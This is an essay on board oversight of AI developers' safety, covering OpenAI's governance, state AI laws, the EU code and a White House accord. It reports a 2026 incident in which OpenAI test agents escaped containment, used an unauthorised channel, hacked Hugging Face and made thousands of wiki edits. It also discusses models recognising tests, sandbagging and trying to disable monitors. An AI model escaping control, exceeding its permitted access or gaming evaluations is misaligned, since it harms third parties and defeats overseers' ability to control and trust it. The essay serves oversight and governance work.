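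Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee's part-time members would struggle to use their access to researchers and models. The nonprofit may have undisclosed help. But the group's report quotes testimony from the nonprofit's chairman, Bret Taylor, that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, not oversight, so his answer does not show that he thought the committee unimportant.

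Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, as does Altman. This helps information move between the two boards, but it means the nonprofit mostly relies on the people who run the company to check it.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an unusual shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Under the safety policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the evidence behind it and any feedback. The officer also had to tell the board about breaches of the policy that posed a material risk, and staff could report suspected breaches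 to the officer anonymously.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which has since been revised, required managers to send directors evidence as well as a conclusion. A release or a breach triggered the report, so there was no regular schedule. Directors depended on two executives to recognise a breach and describe it accurately. Trustees who distrusted the board could replace directors, but they would have needed good information to know when to do so.

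Google, Meta and xAI also published safety frameworks in 2025. These mostly concern decisions by executives and internal groups. Under Google's, for example, internal councils review the response to a dangerous capability, and under xAI's, staff called "risk owners" are responsible for named risks. Outsiders can't tell from these frameworks which test results reach non-executive directors, or how often. The boards may receive far more information than the companies disclose.

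At Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, the board's audit committee oversees risk across a very large business and must divide its time between AI safety, privacy, competition law and the accounts. Directors may also find it hard to insist on information. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors have little chance of replacing him if he refuses to provide it.

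### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An agent is a program that can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated these agents from the internet.

In the table below, events up to 7 July come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's technical report and a conference talk. Later events come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times and based partly on unnamed sources.

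| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start communicating through an unauthorised channel by 12 May. A team at OpenAI notices but doesn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
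| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs in the company's logs that its agents had escaped |
| About 20 July | The two companies discuss the breach for the first time |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The public record does not show when any director learned of these events. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain the agents, or took part in the decisions that followed. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation, so the members knew about the breach by then, but it is unclear what they knew during the ten weeks between 12 May and 21 July. The record shows only slightly more about senior executives, because most accounts refer only to "OpenAI" or its staff.

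This gap makes it impossible to judge the committee. If staff never told anyone senior about the decision on 27 June, the committee had nothing to act on. If the committee heard about the suspicious activity and accepted the advice to continue, it made a serious mistake. It could also have received a summary that called the activity a minor technical fault.

The timing of briefings may have contributed. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases, but these agents escaped during internal testing, before OpenAI had released one of the models involved. The committee's formal authority also covers development, so it was entitled to ask about tests. But a committee that expects to hear about a model shortly before release may not ask about its behavior in tests two months earlier.

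Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. Reuters' sources said that staff found the clues in the logs before the two companies spoke. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report had several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Directors should want to know which account is right, because it would show whether OpenAI had some ability to detect an escape, even if late, or whether its monitoring had failed completely.

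Directors could later read an outside account. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine its records. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack, and gave the researchers a total of six days in its offices. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argued that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which the researchers did not cover, was probably more important. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication of their report, and would use what it learned to improve future investigations.

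The researchers' report was more independent than a management briefing, but OpenAI had decided what they could investigate. It is unclear whether the committee approved those limits or knew about them. If managers set the limits alone, they decided the scope of an investigation into themselves.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. A spokesman said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked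 constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A director could not tell from the number 80 whether the company's control over its agents was getting better or worse. The director would also need the date and seriousness of each incident and the number of tests. If the committee received a list with those details before the Attorney General asked for one, its information was much better than the public record suggests. The lawsuit may eventually reveal whether it did, as the shareholders' suits at Boeing made that board's papers public.

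### The wiki incident

OpenAI's agents had also been active on a German-language coding wiki, where outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits beginning in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it.

OpenAI said it had classed the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in technical publications, and it considered this case similar to others it had already published. By contrast, it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after the companies began working together on it.

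The label therefore determined how quickly the public heard. BP had a similar problem when it classed spills as environmental incidents. Even if an engineer at OpenAI had promptly and correctly reported the wiki edits as misalignment, they would have gone into a slower channel than the breach.

OpenAI's explanation covers public disclosure, but not when executives or the committee learned about the wiki. A company may have good reasons not to publish every strange test result, since some are trivial and others could help an attacker, but neither reason justifies keeping a serious incident from directors. OpenAI acknowledged that it and other developers lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework.

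### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He will also attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

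In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A constant 4% a year would give about 12% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so he apparently expects the annual risk to rise. He stressed that the figures were subjective and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

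Investigators recommended this kind of director for BP's board after Texas City. Christiano should be able to recognise a worrying test result and ask for the data behind it. But he can do this only if he sees the result, and he is a part-time director. He wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, but at present outsiders can verify very little about the committee itself.

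The appointment may also satisfy a condition of the restructuring. OpenAI needed, by late October 2026, a director besides Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version of this condition. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which someone could read as requiring a person who was already on the board in 2025. That reading seems too strict, since a newcomer is no less independent of OpenAI Group's board.

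### The letter from three dismissed employees

A month later the committee received information that managers had not prepared. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two advisory groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations.

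They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may deal with outsiders, and to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. They also asked it not to build models that are harder to monitor. Developers can often spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but the three warned that this was becoming less reliable.

Their accounts of the dismissals differ from the company's:

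- Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that the company gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.
- Mikita Balesni worked on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.
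- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

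Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers could have broken a rule while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more harshly against people who had annoyed it. The best evidence would be the written policies in force at the time, the investigation's findings, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same things.

The committee is well placed to examine that evidence because the nonprofit can ask for access to OpenAI Group's employees. It has not said publicly whether it examined the evidence. The published reply to a letter addressed to directors came from managers, though the committee may have answered privately.

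Balesni also said in the letter that he had discussed his work on monitoring informally with board members as well as executives. Such conversations can give directors information that no manager has summarised, but they depend on employees feeling safe enough to have them. If the committee now hears fewer concerns from staff, the drop could mean that there are fewer problems or that staff are less willing to report them. Boeing's directors faced the same ambiguity when Speak Up reports fell.

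One of the letter's requests has made progress. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four may see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible, depending on the assessment. Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. The committee would gain most if all four also reported their findings to it directly, without waiting for managers to pass them on or summarise them.

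## Applying high-hazard practices to AI developers' boards

OpenAI can decide whether its outside assessors report to its directors, because the American laws on frontier AI don't specify this. Legislators wrote those laws mainly to inform governments and the public. A few provisions concern boards, and two voluntary agreements go further.

| Rule | What directors should receive | Force |
|---|---|---|
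| California's SB 53 | Anonymous staff warnings and the company's responses, at least once a quarter | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No staff warnings or audit reports | Law, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same quarterly warnings as in California, and an outside audit that the company must publish | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assurance from internal auditors about how the company manages its most serious risks | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
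| White House accord | Reports from safety teams and from internal and external auditors | Voluntary, with no penalty |

### What the state laws give directors

California's law, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to giving directors a right to bad news about safety. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, these companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at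 least once a quarter.

The rule covers only what employees report through this channel, so test results, incidents and overdue repairs can stay with managers. It also protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repairs a crashed server and notices that AI agents caused the crash might not be protected. If warnings arrive at random points in the quarter, the company can hold them for about six and a half weeks on average before it has to share them.

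If a warning accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, although this rule does not forbid it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the matching Illinois duty as providing quarterly "summaries", while the California statute refers to the disclosures themselves. Managers would write the summaries and could filter what the board sees, so directors should ask for the original wording, with anything that identifies the employee removed.

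California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law does not require them to send either report to their boards, so state officials will often know more about these risks and incidents than directors do. Directors can ask for copies of both reports.

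Those copies are worth having because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A $1 million penalty is modest, equal to about 17.5 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The ban isn't limited to public statements, but a court might not treat a manager's briefing to the company's own board as a statement by the company.

Directors should not use the law's definition of a critical safety incident to decide what gets reported to them, because they might then hear about almost no incidents. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face might not qualify if it injured nobody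 and the agents had not deceived their developer.

New York's RAISE Act adds little for directors. It requires developers to write safety plans, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has no whistleblower provisions and that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. Another law firm, Akerman, pointed out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their plans.

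Illinois tries to fill that gap with a law that takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any deviations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

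In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has useful safeguards for the auditor's independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the bill does not require the auditor to meet the board. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, so directors could learn of the findings from the company's website. Directors should insist on seeing the full report and hearing from the auditor without managers present.

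These laws may affect directors more through the oversight duty. Under California's SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Before SB 53, skipping a test promised in the framework might have been only a business decision. Now, if the directors of a Delaware company knowingly allow this, shareholders can argue that the directors let the company break the law, which is bad faith. A company could reduce this risk by writing a vaguer framework, but it would have to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

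### Two voluntary agreements

The EU's code of practice is more specific about who should inform the board. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility four ways:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages serious risks.
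- Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how well they do it.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate.

If the head of research tells directors that a model passed its tests, the directors can ask two other people about the results. Under the code, boards should also oversee whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team can't run long tests if product teams are using all the machines.

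A company that follows this division of duties has presumably met its commitment, but the code also allows other arrangements. The company may assign oversight to a council outside the board, in which case its non-executive directors could still hear very little.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with boards more directly. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee should "oversee and receive reports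 from" the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors. It should also make sure that the problems they find are fixed.

If companies follow the accord, directors will have several ways to hear bad news without going through the chief executive. None of the three state laws offers as much. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

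The companies agreed dates with the government on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord, which is a narrower question than whether the models are safe.

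OpenAI will also have to decide which board the committee belongs to, since its existing safety committee is part of the nonprofit.

### Internal auditors, outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which first appeared in 2023. He drew on a model that large companies already use, in which the people who build and release products are responsible for the risks they create, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board instead of the chief executive. The EU code divides duties in much the same way.

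Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also accepted that auditors slow work down, can be captured by senior managers, and help only if they can recognise bad practice.

Internal auditors could find failures that a safety team's test results don't show. Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test every new version of a model before employees use it widely. An auditor could pick 20 versions at random from the computing logs and ask for the test record of each. Any missing records would show that the company is breaking its own rule, even if every test staff ran had a good result. An auditor at OpenAI who sampled closed alerts in the same way might have questioned the June 2026 advice that staff didn't need to stop a suspicious test.

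This kind of audit can show that staff ran a test but not that the test was any good. HSE saw the same weakness in companies' safety audits. Internal auditors also work for the company they audit, so to give them some protection, the board committee should appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve the annual audit plan.

Outside auditors depend less on managers, but yearly audits are infrequent for a company that may release several models between them. Embedded evaluators, such as those OpenAI named in November 2026, work inside the company for longer periods. Their closest older equivalent is the NRC's resident inspectors, although a nuclear company can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

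OpenAI's earlier limits on METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach show why the terms matter. A board committee could require the following in every contract:

- The evaluators choose at least some of what they examine.
- They send their findings to the committee and to managers at the same time.
- Only the committee can end their work early.
- They may say publicly if the company refused them something important.

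Evaluators who have long access can become friendly with the staff whose work they judge, and may also want to keep one of the few possible customers for their services. To reduce these risks, the committee could rotate evaluators between teams or occasionally ask a different organisation to repeat their work.

### A board report on one page

More sources of information will help part-time directors only if they can see how the pieces fit together. The invented report below shows what a developer could give its board before deciding whether to release a new model, B, in place of model A. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals or upper limits.

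| Subject | Last quarter, model A | This quarter, model B | What directors should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents: an agent entered a system without permission | 3 in 40,000 runs | 9 in 60,000 runs | The rate has doubled. With no real change, model B would still do this badly about 23% of the time |
| Failed safeguards: the monitor missed a violation that staff had planted | 6 of 200 (1% to 6%) | 14 of 200 (4% to 11%) | The result is over the 5% limit that the board set in January, though the true rate may not be |
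| Evaluation: the model tried to disable its monitor | 0 of 1,000 (up to 0.3%) | 0 of 1,000 (up to 0.3%) | The model may have recognised some of the tests |
| Overdue fixes | 2 of 19 | 5 of 22 | The oldest is 74 days late. It would automatically cut off an agent that leaves its test environment |
| Dissenting staff | None | 2 of 7 safety reviewers oppose release | "We don't know why the monitor got worse" |

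A director with no technical background can see the problem by reading the rows together. Model B may break out more often, the monitor misses more violations, and the company hasn't finished the device that would stop an escape. No single figure is conclusive, but together they are a good reason to ask whether the company could release model B without its agent functions until the device works.

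Reviewers who disagree should write their own line. Managers may reply to it but not edit it, since a summary such as "some reviewers requested further analysis" would leave out what the objection was. If the line reads "none", directors need to know whether anyone felt able to object. The EU code suggests anonymous surveys of whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, and the results could go beside the number of dissenters.

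Someone other than the head of research should prepare the report, and the internal auditor should check one row against the original records each quarter. The board also has to set the definitions and limits in advance, including what counts as "without permission".

### What 1,000 clean tests can show

A row in the report showing no test failures is reassuring but easy to misread. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 independent test runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times if customers used it a million times (0.003 × 1,000,000).

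The true number of failures may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. A director should therefore ask how much harm one failure could do, since 3,000 attempts to switch off a monitor would be far more serious than 3,000 badly worded emails. To show with 95% confidence that failures would not exceed ten in a million uses, the company would need about 300,000 test runs without a failure.

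The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose staff wrote only 50 different tasks and ran each one 20 times. If the model always does the same thing on the same task, those 1,000 runs count as only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to about 6%, or 60,000 failures in a million uses.

Deliberately difficult tests instead lower the estimated limit on failures in ordinary use. If the model is 100 times more likely to fail in the tests than in ordinary use, 1,000 test runs without a failure would support a limit of only 30 failures per million ordinary runs. Directors therefore need to know how staff chose the tasks as well as how many runs they made.

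### Measures that change with each model

A refinery can count leaks in the same way for 20 years, but an AI developer often has to replace its tests because the old ones become too easy for newer models. Suppose model A fails 4% of the old tests and model B fails 5% of the new ones. A board comparing these figures might conclude that safety has declined slightly. But model A might fail 2% of the new tests, in which case model B fails two and a half times as often, or 10%, in which case the failure rate has halved.

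Running both models on the new tests for one quarter solves this, though it takes some computing time. Companies should also keep a few tests unchanged and secret, so that they can compare results over a longer period and models can't learn the answers in training.

Many indicators of how well the company is run need no such adjustment. Whatever model the company is using, staff can measure how long it takes to notice an escaped agent, or how many safety fixes are overdue, in much the same way. Boards could follow these measures for years, although they would need to interpret them carefully if the company started running ten times as many agents.

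### Models that behave differently in tests

Older industries have a version of this problem, since staff at a nuclear plant may behave better while INPO's evaluators are there. But an AI model may itself pick up clues that it is being tested, which equipment such as a relief valve can't do. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

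Suppose model B recognises 600 of the 1,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 400 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, its passing them all provides no evidence about how it behaves at other times.

Directors can ask how closely the tests resembled real work, though they can't know how many tests a model recognised. According to the EU code, one way to show that results apply outside a test environment is to record how that environment differs from the real world. Incident reports and monitoring of real use become more important than pre-release test scores, because they record what the model does when the consequences are real. They have limits too, because a model that can recognise a test might also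 learn what the monitoring is designed to detect.

Independent checking is at least as useful at an AI developer as in a chemical plant, but inspectors should spend less time repeating the company's tests. An embedded evaluator could examine a random sample of AI agents' actions in the company's own work and compare them with the monitor's reports.

### Too few companies to rank

INPO can tell a board where its plant stands among 95 reactors. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under its rules. A bottom quartile would then contain one to four companies, and one new entrant could change everyone's position. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

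Competition would be a further obstacle to an INPO for AI. Frontier developers compete directly for the same customers and staff, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study an unreleased model. But they share one of the motives that led nuclear companies to create INPO, because a disaster at one developer could bring public anger and strict rules for all of them.

A board can manage without a ranking if it has a fixed standard, such as a maximum share of planted violations that the monitor may miss. An evaluator who works with several developers could also tell each board privately whether its company's safeguards were unusually weak, without naming the others. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A common definition of an escaped agent would be a good first standard, because companies can share incident counts without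 revealing how their models work.

### Decisions that can't wait for a meeting

A board that meets seven times a year has about seven weeks between meetings, but an incident can unfold and its reporting deadline can pass within days. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so over three days. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Illinois legislators set a limit of 72 hours for critical safety incidents.

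Quarterly reports are useless in an emergency such as an AI agent leaving its test environment, and part-time directors shouldn't be the people who stop a dangerous test. Nuclear operators can shut down a reactor without waiting for the board. An AI developer's directors could likewise decide in advance that any engineer on duty may stop the agent, and that nobody may restart the test without a second team's approval. For the most serious incidents, restarting could also require the committee chair's agreement.

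Boeing's aim of informing directors within 24 hours would work for AI developers too. A developer could tell its directors in three sentences what happened, whether it has stopped, and what the company doesn't yet know. At the next full meeting, directors could use a written record to check whether staff followed the rules and whether anyone hesitated to stop a valuable test.

An AI developer usually sets its own release deadlines, so if managers give directors a 200-page safety report two days before launch, the directors can delay the launch. They are more likely to do so if they agreed beforehand how many days they need to review a report.

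### The case for acting now

Supporters of stronger board oversight can point to past accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Directors already approve releases and budgets based on what managers tell them, and they will keep doing so even if better information is delayed.

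Current practice also leaves room for improvement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the EU's safety chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing. Most of the practices compared here are cheap for companies that spend billions on computing. Even without a mature science of AI risk, a developer can count overdue fixes, tell directors about an escape within a day, and let a dissenting employee write two sentences.

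The oil and chemical industry developed its four tiers of safety indicators only after 15 people had died at Texas City. If agreement on measures for AI also comes only after an accident, that accident could be much larger.

### The case that it is premature or ceremonial

Critics can reply that financial auditors have shared accounting rules, while there is no agreed definition of a safe frontier model. The Illinois bill tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors can't use those to judge whether a sabotage test is realistic. They may then check what is easiest, such as whether the company published its framework on time. A clean report could make directors less careful, much as low injury rates did at BP.

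Rigid structures can also interfere with important work. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) cautions that the code's guidelines on compliance and audit may conflict with companies' existing processes. A small safety team that spends each month preparing board papers has less time to find problems.

The criticism that such measures are merely ceremonial is more serious for the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". A company can choose a friendly auditor, appoint a committee and hold a short meeting in January while still keeping its commitments. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's shareholder votes would also limit what a committee there could do.

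The objection that oversight is premature is persuasive against giving each developer a single safety score, which would look far more precise than the tests allow. But it is a weak reason to delay reporting incidents, missed violations and late repairs, since this requires only clear definitions and honest records. A board could start with those reports and treat evaluation results as provisional until the tests improve.

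Outsiders could judge whether the accord is more than symbolic if the companies disclose what they have done. By February 2027, each signatory could publish the names of its committee members and its auditor, the date of the first meeting, whether the auditor spoke to directors without managers present, and how many problems remained open. It could also report whether the committee had delayed a release or changed a budget.
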